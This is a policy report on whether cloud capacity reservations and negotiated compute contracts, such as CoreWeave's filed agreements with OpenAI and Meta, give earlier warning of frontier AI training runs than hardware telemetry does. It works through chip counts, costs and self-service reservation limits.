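# Capacity reservations and sales contracts as early signals of frontier AI training runs

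## What is claimed about cloud contracts and training runs

A capacity reservation is an agreement that sets aside computing hardware for one customer over a stated period. The largest reservations interest people who work on AI governance because a developer preparing to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) needs more hardware than it can usually rent on the spot. It has to ask in advance, so the cloud company's sales staff may learn of a large training run before it starts. Egan and Heim (2023) first made this argument in full in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, as part of their case that the US government should make cloud companies check who their biggest AI customers are.

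### Training runs and the firms that rent out hardware

Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from a large dataset, and a training run is one continuous effort to train one model. A run requires an immense number of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Accelerators are chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, built to do AI calculations quickly. A single accelerator would still need thousands of years to complete a frontier-scale run, so developers divide the work among thousands or tens of thousands of them.

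Those chips have to communicate throughout the run. In one common arrangement, each accelerator works on a different share of the data. At every step, the accelerators add together the corrections they have computed, and all of them apply the same update to the model before continuing. A slow link leaves expensive chips idle, so developers prefer to train on one cluster, a group of computers (nodes, each holding several accelerators) joined by very fast connections. Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, depends less on fast connections between chips. It may need more chips in total, but an operator can place separate copies of the model in different data centres. Newer methods of distributed training loosen the constraint on training too, although developers still prefer large clusters, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

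A compute provider owns or operates such hardware and rents out access to it over a network. Providers include large general clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and specialised firms such as CoreWeave. Many AI developers rent because building a data centre takes a great deal of money up front. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes on-demand nodes, which providers bill in increments of seconds to hours, from reserved nodes, which a customer holds for days to months. Customers can book some reserved capacity on published terms through the provider's console (a self-service reservation). Larger amounts tend to require a contract negotiated with the provider's sales team (a negotiated commitment).

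A provider that rents out hardware has two kinds of information about a customer. Commercial records are the orders, contracts and invoices. Telemetry is the measurements the machines produce while a workload runs, such as power draw, utilisation and network traffic. The table below uses the classification that Heim and colleagues drew up from interviews, public data and the privacy policies of large and small providers. The timing column is inferred from what each item measures.

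| Information | Examples | When it first exists | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment data | When the customer registers | Much of it |
| Orders and billing | Hardware configuration requested; hours of use | Configuration at the order; hours once machines are in use | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Once a workload runs | In part, probably with a loss of performance |
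| Node telemetry | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Once a workload runs | In part, probably with a loss of performance |

The case for contracts as an early signal of training runs rests on the order and the negotiation before it, because both precede the work. An invoice for metered hours grows as the work is done, so it gives no more warning than a power meter does.

Neither kind of information includes the customer's code or training data. Providers typically design their services so that they cannot inspect these, because customers insist on confidentiality.

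### How to count computation

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the calculations done in total. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware does them. The two relate as distance does to speed, and writers mix them up often enough to cause trouble. For a cluster of identical accelerators,

total FLOP = number of accelerators × peak FLOP/s of each × utilisation × seconds of use,

where utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment that the same two researchers sent to the US Commerce Department that December, worked an example. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 60 days, at 40% utilisation, needs at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the relevant precision. The run uses roughly 70 million chip-hours, and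 at the price of $5 an hour that they assumed, it costs about $350 million.

A provider can calculate a customer's compute budget from the contract alone, since the contract states the type of chip, the number of chips and the rental period. The compute budget is the most FLOP the customer could perform with what it has rented. A customer with a budget of 10^26 FLOP could do one frontier-scale training run, fifty smaller ones, or no training at all.

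Lawmakers use such totals as compute thresholds, applying a rule to a model if its training took more than a given number of operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, used 10^26 for its reporting duties. High thresholds are attractive because they exempt nearly everyone. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, counted three or four existing systems above the European figure at the time. They also noted that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations, so a specialised model with dangerous abilities could fall far below any threshold meant for frontier systems. Contracts, similarly, can reveal only projects that use a lot of compute.

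Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. US law makes banks identify their customers, establish who ultimately owns them, examine risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim propose that compute providers do something similar for customers above a threshold. The information collected would include a broad statement of what the computing power is for and, where relevant, details of anyone the customer sublets it to. Once banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting them into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A developer could split its orders for accelerators in the same way.

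### The argument of 2023

Egan and Heim make the argument about contracts in their appendix, where they respond to an objection to their own scheme. A customer's total FLOP accumulates with use and need not be set in advance. The total starts at zero whether the customer will eventually use 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP, so a check that waits for it to cross a threshold may come when the run is nearly over. The total is also an imprecise measure of the compute used to train any one model, because developers make repeated trials along the way. Egan and Heim suggest that overall use could be two to four times the compute of the training itself.

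They base their answer on how the market works. Accelerators are scarce, so a customer that wants thousands must request them ahead of time. Developers want one large connected cluster rather than the same number of chips scattered over several sites. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which may already do something like KYC to make sure the customer will pay. They infer from this that providers are, "practically speaking", already aware of large orders and can carry out the required checks at that point.

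Many contracts state the total amount of computing power, but some customers don't know their needs at signing and buy more as they go. For these customers, Egan and Heim propose a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access.

In the appendix, Egan and Heim expect most customers to stay far below the threshold, a few to exceed it from the outset, and hardly any to fall in between. AI projects differ by orders of magnitude in compute use, and therefore in cost, and few developers can pay for the largest. If they are right, a provider can set its warning level somewhat below the threshold without flagging many ordinary customers. The initial order would also be informative, because a customer headed for frontier-scale training would be recognizable when it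 signs. Neither would hold if there were many mid-sized customers, each adding capacity every few months.

Each of the three premises supports a different part of the claim, and any one could fail without the others. Scarcity explains why customers book early, since they would have no reason to if capacity were plentiful. The need for a connected cluster explains why a developer places one order with one provider. Without that need, it could spread its purchases, and no single sales team would see the total demand. The high price explains why people who ask questions about the buyer get involved. Scarcity seems the premise most likely to stop holding, because it describes the chip market of 2023, whereas large orders would attract a salesperson's attention even in a glut.

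Two months later Heim and Egan repeated the case to the Commerce Department with larger numbers. In the October paper they had suggested a threshold around the compute used for GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train, so they referred to thousands of GPUs. In the December comment they used the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, so they referred to more than 10,000 accelerators, hundreds of millions of dollars and fewer than a dozen developers able to attempt such a run. They added that anyone wanting more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate, and that providers often build a cluster to suit one customer. They called the way customers arrange for connected clusters "somewhat opaque" and wrote that it "presumably" involves talks with sales engineers.

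That wording fairly reflects the strength of the evidence. Egan and Heim reasoned from market practice as they understood it. Neither document counts contracts, compares the date of an order with the start of a run, or cites a source for the claim that large orders go through sales teams or for the figure of 512. The closest thing to fieldwork is six interviews that Heim and colleagues held with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The finding they report from those interviews is that providers often already collect telemetry to understand and optimise customers' workloads, which doesn't bear on contracts. The reasoning is still plausible. It would be odd for a company to build a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a customer it had never spoken to, and commitments have since grown far larger.

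A sales team may also know things about a customer that the government does not. Heim and Egan foresaw the complaint that a KYC rule would duplicate the due diligence providers already do on big transactions. They replied that some companies do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common scheme would give the government consistent reports. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 letter in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, makes a similar argument. It grants that providers probably collect some information on their large customers but calls this "informal awareness", and points out that no binding duty makes them verify customers or tell the government. Its example is Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. This became known only when Reuters journalists went through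 Chinese procurement documents. The case shows that a provider's records can go unused, but it is poor evidence about frontier-scale orders because the letter does not say how much computing power was involved.

### Three claims to test

Egan and Heim set out to show that their scheme was workable, and did not compare contracts with telemetry point by point. Treating the contract as the better early signal of a frontier training run involves three claims, which need different evidence.

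One claim is that the contract comes earlier than telemetry from the run. In a weak sense this is true by definition, because telemetry cannot exist until the run starts. The contract's practical value as a signal depends on the lead time, which is the interval between a signal becoming available and the training run starting. A week might be long enough to check who owns a company but too short for a government to make a decision. A very long lead time is also a problem, because a developer that signs years ahead may not yet know which model it will train.

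Another claim is that contracts are more reliable than telemetry. The table above partly supports this, because a customer can hardly falsify the hardware it has ordered but can alter a workload to mislead telemetry. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI workloads from telemetry with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but Heim and colleagues caution that the test data came mostly from standardised workloads on few hardware configurations, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. Accuracy drops further when a developer spreads training over several providers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though this would also make the contracts a less clear signal.

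Evidence that reliably shows how much capacity a customer has may not reliably show how the customer uses it. Egan and Heim concede that providers can collect statements of purpose but struggle to verify them, and that both training and inference can demand intensive computing. Heim and colleagues say only that a request for tens of thousands of connected accelerators makes large-scale training "much more likely". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) makes a similar distinction when it rates ways to enforce export controls. It gives medium marks for effectiveness to enhanced checks on who a buyer is and to audits of how much capacity a provider has allotted to its customers, and low marks to comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business.

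The remaining claim is that contracts cover most frontier developers. Egan and Heim wrote that few AI developers could practically build and maintain their own data centres. Those that can include some of the developers most likely to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place "at or with" the largest cloud companies. A developer working with a cloud company signs a contract, but a research division inside one may only need an internal allocation. To address this gap, Egan and Heim suggested that large technology firms might keep equivalent records of their internal use.

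## Why a frontier-scale run needs reserved capacity

A developer has to go through a provider's sales team only if its run needs more accelerators, or needs them for longer, than the provider rents out through its website. The number of accelerators needed depends on the size of the run and the speed of the chips, and the large clouds publish what customers can book on their own. In 2023, frontier runs needed so many more accelerators than customers could book this way that a rough estimate was enough to show it, but the gap has since narrowed.

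### The number of accelerators

Rearranging the formula for total FLOP gives the number of accelerators that a run needs:

N = C / (P × u × T),

where C is the total FLOP of the run, P is the peak FLOP/s of each accelerator, u is the utilisation and T is the length of the run in seconds.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak rate of 989×10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for training. (Nvidia also advertises twice that rate, but it applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern, which is not the case in ordinary training.) At 34% utilisation, the chip does about 336×10^12 useful operations a second, or roughly 2.6×10^21 over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). To finish in 90 days, a run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 3,800 H100s, a run of 10^26 needs 38,000, and a run of 5×10^26 needs 191,000.

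Heim and colleagues assume the same utilisation and duration but estimate that 10^26 FLOP would require around 60,000 H100s, over 50% more than the estimate above. Their footnote does not state a peak rate, but the figure implies about 630×10^12 FLOP/s per chip. That is well below the peak of the standard H100. It is also below the peak of the slower plug-in card version, about 756×10^12 FLOP/s, which would give 50,000 chips. They may have allowed for spare machines or interruptions, or they may have made a mistake. Heim and Egan's earlier figure of 48,000 chips, for a shorter run at higher utilisation, converts to about 38,000 under these assumptions, so the lower estimate is probably better. A developer would have to negotiate in either case, because no provider rents out that many chips through a web page.

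The other inputs are uncertain too. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 26,000 H100s at 50% utilisation and 65,000 at 20%. Doubling the length of the run halves the number of chips needed. Some developers now train partly in 8-bit formats, which roughly double the peak rate of recent Nvidia chips, although not every calculation in a run tolerates the lower precision. A provider that knows only the number of chips could easily be wrong by a factor of two about the size of run they could support, but legal thresholds and successive generations of models are usually further apart than that.

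The same work takes fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's B200, one generation after the H100, has a peak of about 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, 2.3 times the H100's. On the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 17,000 B200s.

### What the run costs

Providers usually charge by the chip-hour, and a run takes the same number of chip-hours whether the developer spreads them over three months or six. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 million H100-hours at 34% utilisation.

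Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells self-service reservations called Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, an H100 in its US regions cost $5.191 an hour in the summer of 2026, and a B200 cost $12.355. The table applies those prices to 90-day runs.

| Size of run | H100s | H100-hours | Cost on H100s | B200s | B200-hours | Cost on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
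| 10^25 FLOP | 3,800 | 8.3 million | $43 million | 1,700 | 3.6 million | $45 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,000 | 83 million | $430 million | 17,000 | 36 million | $450 million |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 191,000 | 413 million | $2.1 billion | 84,000 | 182 million | $2.2 billion |

These are list prices for short reservations. A developer that rents tens of thousands of chips for a year will presumably pay less per hour, so the dollar figures are probably upper estimates.

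The newer chip cuts the number of accelerators needed by more than half, but the total cost stays about the same because AWS charges 2.4 times as much for it. AWS also rents the GB200, a version of the same generation in which up to 72 accelerators share one very fast connection, at $10.582 per accelerator-hour. With a peak rate of about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, the GB200 would lower the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run to roughly $350 million.

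Besides the final run, a developer has to pay for trying out designs, testing data mixtures and runs that go badly and are abandoned. If total use is two to four times that of the final run, as Egan and Heim suggest, a 10^26 model takes 165 to 330 million H100-hours and costs between $0.9 billion and $1.7 billion at the AWS price. Much of the experimental work can run on smaller groups of chips and at irregular times, but a developer that has secured 38,000 connected H100s will probably use them for the experiments as well. Doing everything on that cluster would take six months to a year, which is a good reason to rent it for longer than the 90 days of the final run.

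### Why the accelerators must be connected and free together

A developer cannot gather 38,000 accelerators from wherever a provider has a few to spare, because the accelerators have to combine their results at every step of training. A frontier model is also too large for the memory of one accelerator, so developers split it across several, which pass intermediate results to one another many times within each step.

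Providers design their reservations around this. According to *Capacity Blocks for ML*, AWS places the machines in a block close together and connects them with a non-blocking network, so each machine can send data at full speed whatever its neighbours are doing. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* asks the customer to specify a "dense" deployment, which puts the accelerators near each other so that data passes through fewer switches.

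A training run halts whenever any part of it does, so the timing of outages matters. Suppose that each of 38,000 chips is out of order for one hour in a thousand. On average, 38 of them will be down at any moment, and if the developer has no replacements ready, the run has to stop or shrink. On most of its machine types, Google Cloud replaces faulty machines itself. On the largest, the A4X and A4X Max, the customer gets access to every machine in the reservation and manages repairs. Google can also schedule maintenance so that all the machines in a reservation stop at once, which suits a training run but not a website that needs some of its machines running at all times. A customer that rented machines one at a time could hardly arrange any of this.

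The number of buildings that can hold such a cluster is also limited. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which in 2023 they considered enough for a large training run, and they note that only a minority of these contain AI hardware. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that including the server, network and cooling, so a cluster of 38,000 would need more than 50 megawatts. A provider may have only a few sites that can hold a cluster of that size, and it has good reason to know months ahead who will occupy each one.

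### Four ways to buy capacity

The simplest way to rent an accelerator is on demand. The customer starts a machine when it wants one, stops it when finished, and pays for the time in between. Providers set a quota on how many machines each customer may run, but a quota does not guarantee that any machines are free. The GPU cloud Crusoe explains in *GPU Quota vs Capacity* that a customer well within its quota will still get an error message if no suitable machine is idle in the region.

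A provider will almost never have enough idle machines for a frontier-scale run. One that kept 38,000 H100s idle would forgo about $200,000 an hour in revenue at the AWS reservation price, or close to $5 million a day. Crusoe rents its best chips only through reservations: the H100 (in the version built for large servers), the B200, the B300, the GB200 and AMD's MI300X. It offers just two older or smaller GPU types on demand.

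On-demand machines are also more expensive. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads*, a repost of an AWS guide, gives prices for a machine with eight H100s, which then cost $34.608 an hour in a Capacity Block and $55.04 on demand. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the difference comes to about $210 million. A developer would reserve capacity to save that much even if on-demand machines were plentiful.

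Spot capacity is cheaper because the provider sells machines that would otherwise stand idle and takes them back when another customer needs them. Developers can save the model's state at intervals and resume from the last copy, which works well enough for a small job. On a cluster of thousands of chips, losing a few machines interrupts all the others, and the lost time quickly outweighs the discount. Google also offers an option called flex-start, whose machines have a maximum life of seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option*. A developer would need nearly half a million H100s to finish 10^26 FLOP in that time.

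That leaves reservations, either self-service or negotiated. The limits of the self-service products determine which runs can avoid a conversation with the provider's staff.

### The largest run that a customer can book alone

When AWS introduced Capacity Blocks in November 2023, a customer could reserve up to 64 machines, or 512 H100s, for at most 14 days (AWS 2023). At 34% utilisation, that was enough for a run of about 2×10^23 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Heim and Egan give no source for their claim that negotiation usually began at 512 accelerators, but the figure probably comes from this limit.

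AWS has since relaxed the time limit. By February 2025 it was offering blocks of up to six months, as it announced in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available* (2025), and *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* gives the exact maximum as 182 days. One block still holds at most 64 machines, but an organisation can hold several blocks, up to a total of 256 machines on any given date across all its accounts. At eight accelerators per machine, that is 2,048 accelerators.

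Google's equivalent is a future reservation in calendar mode. One request can cover up to 80 GPU machines, or 640 GPUs, for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*. The table shows the largest training run that each of these reservations could support, assuming BF16, 34% utilisation and no compute used for experiments.

| Self-service reservation | Accelerators | Longest period | How far ahead | Largest run on H100s | Largest run on B200s |
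|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, one block in 2023 | 512 | 14 days | 8 weeks | 2×10^23 FLOP | not offered |
| AWS, one block now | 512 | 182 days | 8 weeks | 2.7×10^24 FLOP | 6.2×10^24 FLOP |
| AWS, one organisation's blocks together | 2,048 | 182 days | 8 weeks | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 2.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Google Cloud, one GPU request | 640 | 90 days | 60 days | 1.7×10^24 FLOP | 3.8×10^24 FLOP |

Google also lets customers reserve up to 1,024 of its TPU chips for 90 days, and shows availability up to 120 days ahead. If the newest version on offer, the TPU7x, has a peak of about 2.3×10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, such a reservation allows a run of about 6×10^24 FLOP.

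So on paper an AWS customer can now exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without speaking to anyone. It would have to use its whole allowance of H100s for half a year, or rent some 1,700 B200s for three months. In practice this would be harder. AWS promises to place machines close together only within a block, and customers cannot join blocks using placement groups, the setting that normally lets them request machines near each other. Four blocks could end up in different parts of a data centre or in different regions. AWS does not offer blocks of 64 machines for every type of chip in every region, and four of them would have to be available over the same months. If experiments take up half to three quarters of the computing, the largest final run on 2,048 B200s falls to between 6×10^24 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

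AWS lets customers extend their blocks, but this is too slow for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take four and a half years on 2,048 H100s or about two years on 2,048 B200s. By then, competitors would have trained better models on newer hardware.

The self-service products differ most from what Egan and Heim assumed about large orders and sales teams in how much money a customer can spend. A single AWS block of H100s for the full 182 days costs about $12 million, and one of B200s about $28 million. An organisation that filled its allowance with B200s would pay $110 million. It is not known whether anyone has spent that much through the AWS console, and someone at AWS would very likely call a customer who tried. But AWS takes the reservation fee up front and does not allow cancellations, so it does not need to check whether the customer can pay.

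Microsoft's cloud, Azure, requires customers to have enough quota to reserve capacity, just as they would need to start the machines, and offers reservations only for certain machine types. Its reservations also exclude proximity placement groups, the Azure setting that keeps machines close together, according to Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation*, which covers the Azure service in China. That restriction makes the reservations a poor way to assemble a training cluster, though they can still guarantee a customer a number of machines.

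### Where the sales team comes in

According to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*, a customer who wants a reservation of more than 90 days must first contact their account team, the Google employees assigned to them. The team drafts a reservation from the customer's specifications, and the customer reviews and submits it. Google then approves it within minutes, so the human judgement comes before the formal request. Once Google has begun to set the capacity aside, the customer has to pay for it from the start date, whether or not they use it. In calendar mode, by contrast, Google approves a successful request within a minute, which leaves no time for anyone to review it.

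Customers may have to talk to Google's staff for reasons other than the size and duration of their order. Google offers its A4X and A4X Max machines, which contain Nvidia's GB200 and its successor, only through an account team, however few the customer wants. It also refers customers who are ineligible for calendar mode to its account or sales staff. These rules are commercial policy and could change quickly. AWS rents GB200s by self-service, so there is no technical need for a salesperson to be involved in renting that chip.

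Customers may also contact a cloud provider before they have to. The AWS guide that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted advises customers who need significant GPU capacity for a production launch or a large event to start planning with their AWS account team at least three weeks ahead. The guide concerns short-term capacity, well below frontier scale. If AWS wants to hear from those customers, it presumably hears from larger ones too. But customers can easily ignore this advice, and a developer that wanted to avoid attention would do so.

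### The shortage of 2026

Scarcity looked like the part of the 2023 argument most likely to stop being true, but it still holds three years later. Rental prices normally fall as a chip ages and faster ones arrive, but AWS has been raising the price of its older chips. In a worked example dated March 2025, AWS prices a machine with eight H100s in Ohio at $31.464 an hour. By the summer of 2026, the same machine cost $41.528 an hour, 32% more.

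AWS had raised its prices for GPU reservations twice in 2026 by July. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* covered the first increase, which raised the price of a machine with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) covered the second, which took effect on 1 July. That increase accounted for most of the rise and took the price to $47.76, 38% above the original. AWS says it sets these prices according to supply and demand, and it scheduled another revision for October.

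AWS raised prices twice within about half a year on chips that Nvidia has already superseded, which is hard to explain unless demand for accelerators exceeds supply. The increases are still only indirect evidence of a shortage, because AWS could have raised prices after its own costs rose or after it learned that customers would pay more. Crusoe's refusal to rent its better chips on demand is also consistent with a shortage, although a provider might prefer the steady income from reservations in any market.

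The shortage's effect on contract length is harder to establish because providers generally do not publish the terms they negotiate, but customers have an incentive to seek longer contracts. AWS fixes the price of a reservation at purchase, even if the reservation starts after a price rise, so a customer that expects another increase has reason to book as much time as it can. Self-service customers can book only eight weeks ahead, so a customer that wants to hold a price or a cluster for a year has to negotiate. Google Cloud gives discounts on reservations of a year or more, with better terms from three years, but this is a common way to price cloud computing and may have nothing to do with scarcity. The 2026 shortage also cannot explain why AWS lengthened its blocks from two weeks to six months, because AWS had already done so by February 2025.

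In a GPU glut, customers would have less reason to book early, and providers might leave more machines available on demand. But providers still wouldn't keep a cluster of 17,000 connected B200s spare, because they would lose millions of dollars a day by leaving it idle. Runs of 10^26 FLOP and above need reservations because of the size and cost of the cluster, and the shortage mainly affects how far ahead the customer has to ask.

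### Where the line falls

For now, we can safely assume that a developer must negotiate for the capacity to train at 10^26 FLOP. A 90-day run at that scale needs about eight times as many B200s as AWS will let one organisation reserve by self-service, or nineteen times as many H100s. At 5×10^26 FLOP, both ratios are five times as high. At 10^25 FLOP, the assumption is no longer reliable. A developer can reach that scale on AWS's published terms if it can make several blocks work together. A single block of B200s for 182 days might be enough if the developer trains mostly in an 8-bit format without losing much utilisation.

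The self-service limit moves relative to legal thresholds because providers define it in machines and days, while laws define the thresholds in FLOP. AWS's limit of 64 machines per block has not changed since 2023, yet the largest run that fits in a block has grown about thirtyfold. Longer reservations account for a factor of thirteen and the faster chip for the rest. If AWS kept its current limits and each of the next two chip generations improved as much as the B200 did on the H100, one organisation's self-service allowance would pass 10^26 FLOP. A provider could make this happen sooner by raising its limits or later by lowering them, and no law requires it to consider the effect on threshold-based rules.

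Heim and colleagues observe that each new generation of frontier models usually takes about ten times the training compute of the last. While that continues, the largest runs will stay well beyond what a customer can book alone, even if runs at a fixed threshold such as 10^26 come within reach. The cost of a run at that threshold changes more slowly than the number of chips it needs. At 2026 prices, a 10^26 run costs about as much on B200s as on H100s, so for some years a developer attempting one will probably have to commit hundreds of millions of dollars.

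## What a provider learns from negotiating and signing

By the time a provider signs a negotiated contract, it knows which chips the developer wants and how many, on what kind of network, when the developer wants them and for how long, and how the developer will pay, but it may know very little about the model.

Most providers keep such contracts private, but the GPU cloud CoreWeave had to describe its business in detail when it went public in March 2025. Its later filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) include redacted copies of its agreements with OpenAI and Meta. These documents are good evidence of how one provider sells to a few very large customers, though the general clouds may do some things differently.

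### One order, step by step

Suppose a developer wants 17,000 connected B200s for four years, an ordinary contract length for CoreWeave. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. According to CoreWeave's *Prospectus* (2025), its customers typically reserve capacity for two to five years, and such contracts brought in 20% of its revenue in 2022 and 96% in 2024. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four a year earlier.

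CoreWeave's salespeople focus on named AI labs and large companies, so they probably know who the developer is before it contacts them. They learn from the first inquiry roughly how many chips it wants and by when. They presumably keep emails and notes, but nothing binds either side yet. An inquiry is weak evidence of a coming run, because a developer can ask three providers for the same cluster and sign with one or none.

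The provider's finance and legal staff must then judge whether the developer can pay for four years. CoreWeave reports that the vast majority of its revenue from long-term contracts comes from customers with investment-grade credit ratings, which means rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. A young AI company without a rating would presumably have to show who is funding it.

A sales contract need not name the customer's owners. In CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, OpenAI promises that it has identified itself accurately, is not on a US sanctions list and is not insolvent, but it does not list its owners. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect the names of directors, senior managers and anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it, and check them against government registries. They expect customers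 to have these details ready, because companies already need them for their banks.

Engineers on both sides work out the hardware. A clause on security testing in the OpenAI agreement refers to parts of CoreWeave's systems that follow OpenAI's specifications, and a provider that builds to its customer's specifications knows the design in detail. Egan and Heim note that customers generally specify the type of cluster and its networking in the order, and that both tend to vary with the cluster's purpose. The engineers also learn how much storage the developer wants, which CoreWeave sells separately by the gigabyte. If OpenAI asks for a feature that CoreWeave doesn't offer, the two companies sign a further order form or an addendum, which leaves a written record of the request.

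CoreWeave generally charges a fixed price per chip-hour for the whole term and bills monthly for the reserved capacity. These contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. If our developer agreed to $4 per chip-hour, about a third of what AWS charges for a short reservation, the four-year contract would cost $2.4 billion. CoreWeave's customers have on average paid 15% to 25% of the contract's value in advance. For this order, the developer would owe between $360 million and $600 million around the time of signing, before it could use any of the chips.

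The parties usually write this down in two documents. A master agreement contains the general legal terms and can cover many purchases. An order form records a particular purchase, including the type and amount of hardware, so it is the more useful document for spotting signs of a training run.

Once the customer signs, other companies find out. CoreWeave usually orders the machines at the same time, and it typically doesn't buy hardware without a matching contract. IREN, a data centre operator, likewise announced its order for chips from Dell together with the chip model, five-year term and Texas site of its contract with Microsoft (IREN, 2025). IREN will deliver the capacity in tranches across four data centres, with a 20% prepayment for each tranche, according to TechInformed's report on the company's SEC filing. From such a schedule, the provider can work out roughly how many chips the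 customer will have in any given month, and so the earliest date a run of a given size could start.

Lenders also learn about the order, because CoreWeave borrows against its contracts. A loan document that CoreWeave filed refers to an "Amended and Restated" version of order form number one, with the customer's name and the date blacked out. The wording shows that the parties revised the order, so a regulator that relied on the original form could get the number of chips wrong.

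CoreWeave takes about three months to install the machines. Providers usually run new hardware continuously under heavy load to find faulty parts, a process known as burn-in. A customer spending billions would presumably run its own tests before accepting the cluster, although the readable parts of the OpenAI agreement don't mention such tests. CoreWeave starts to record revenue when installation is complete, so its accountants know when the cluster became available for use.

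Of CoreWeave's five largest long-term customers at the end of 2024, three had signed for more capacity within a year of their first purchase. The additions came to $7.8 billion, about four times the value of the first contracts. Egan and Heim suggest looking again at a customer whose purchases outgrow its stated project, but if the biggest customers routinely multiply their orders within a year, this rule would flag most of them. However, by that ratio the three first contracts were worth around $2 billion in total, so these customers were probably very large buyers from the start.

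### What the filed agreements contain

The public copy of the OpenAI agreement has the master terms but no order form. CoreWeave also redacted parts of the master terms, saying they were immaterial to investors and of a kind it treats as confidential.

| Item | Where the parties record it | In the public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's legal name and address | Master agreement | Readable |
| Promises about identity, sanctions and solvency | Master agreement | Readable |
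| Permitted use | Master agreement | Readable |
| Deadlines for paying and for remedying a breach | Master agreement | Blacked out |
| Limits on liability | Master agreement | Blacked out |
| Approved subcontractors | Master agreement | Blacked out |
| Type and amount of hardware | Order form | Not attached |
| Technical specifications | Order form | Not attached |
| Prices | Order form | Not attached |

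An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about OpenAI's legal rights but can't calculate its compute budget, whereas CoreWeave's staff can. The order for 17,000 B200s over four years would provide about 1.6×10^27 FLOP at 34% utilisation, enough for sixteen successive runs of 10^26 FLOP. The developer is unlikely to use it all on one model. The total mostly reflects the length of the contract, so the number of connected chips is a better guide to the largest run the developer could complete in a few months.

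Some large contracts don't specify any hardware. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, also lets Meta buy "bulk credits" in advance and spend them on any of CoreWeave's machines on demand. The provider can learn from an order for credits how much the customer expects to spend, but not whether it wants a connected cluster. Until 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused, under a contract worth $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This contract protects CoreWeave against weak demand and doesn't imply that Nvidia is planning a training run. A rule based only on the dollar value of contracts would count both as orders for clusters.

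### Commitments and guarantees

A customer that has signed for capacity may still not get it. Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* (January 2026) tells customers to distinguish between a capacity commitment and a capacity guarantee. Many providers promise only "commercially reasonable efforts" to make capacity available and keep broad rights to divide it among their customers. During a shortage, a customer on such terms may have no useful remedy if the provider doesn't supply the chips. Some contracts also leave unclear where the hardware will be and whether it is dedicated to one customer.

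Take-or-pay terms require the customer to pay for the capacity the provider supplies, without requiring the provider to supply it. A signed order with these terms is therefore better evidence of the capacity a developer plans to have than of the capacity it will have on a particular date.

OpenAI negotiated fairly firm terms. Its reservations give it exclusive use of a stated amount and type of hardware, and CoreWeave can't change the technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent. CoreWeave may substitute equivalent equipment only if this doesn't cause delay or worsen the service. OpenAI can cancel an order and recover unused prepayments if events outside CoreWeave's control, such as a power failure or government restrictions, interrupt the service for 30 days. In the agreement with Meta, those events include a regional power shortage. Morgan Lewis advises customers to be wary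 of such clauses, since anyone in the industry can now foresee a shortage.

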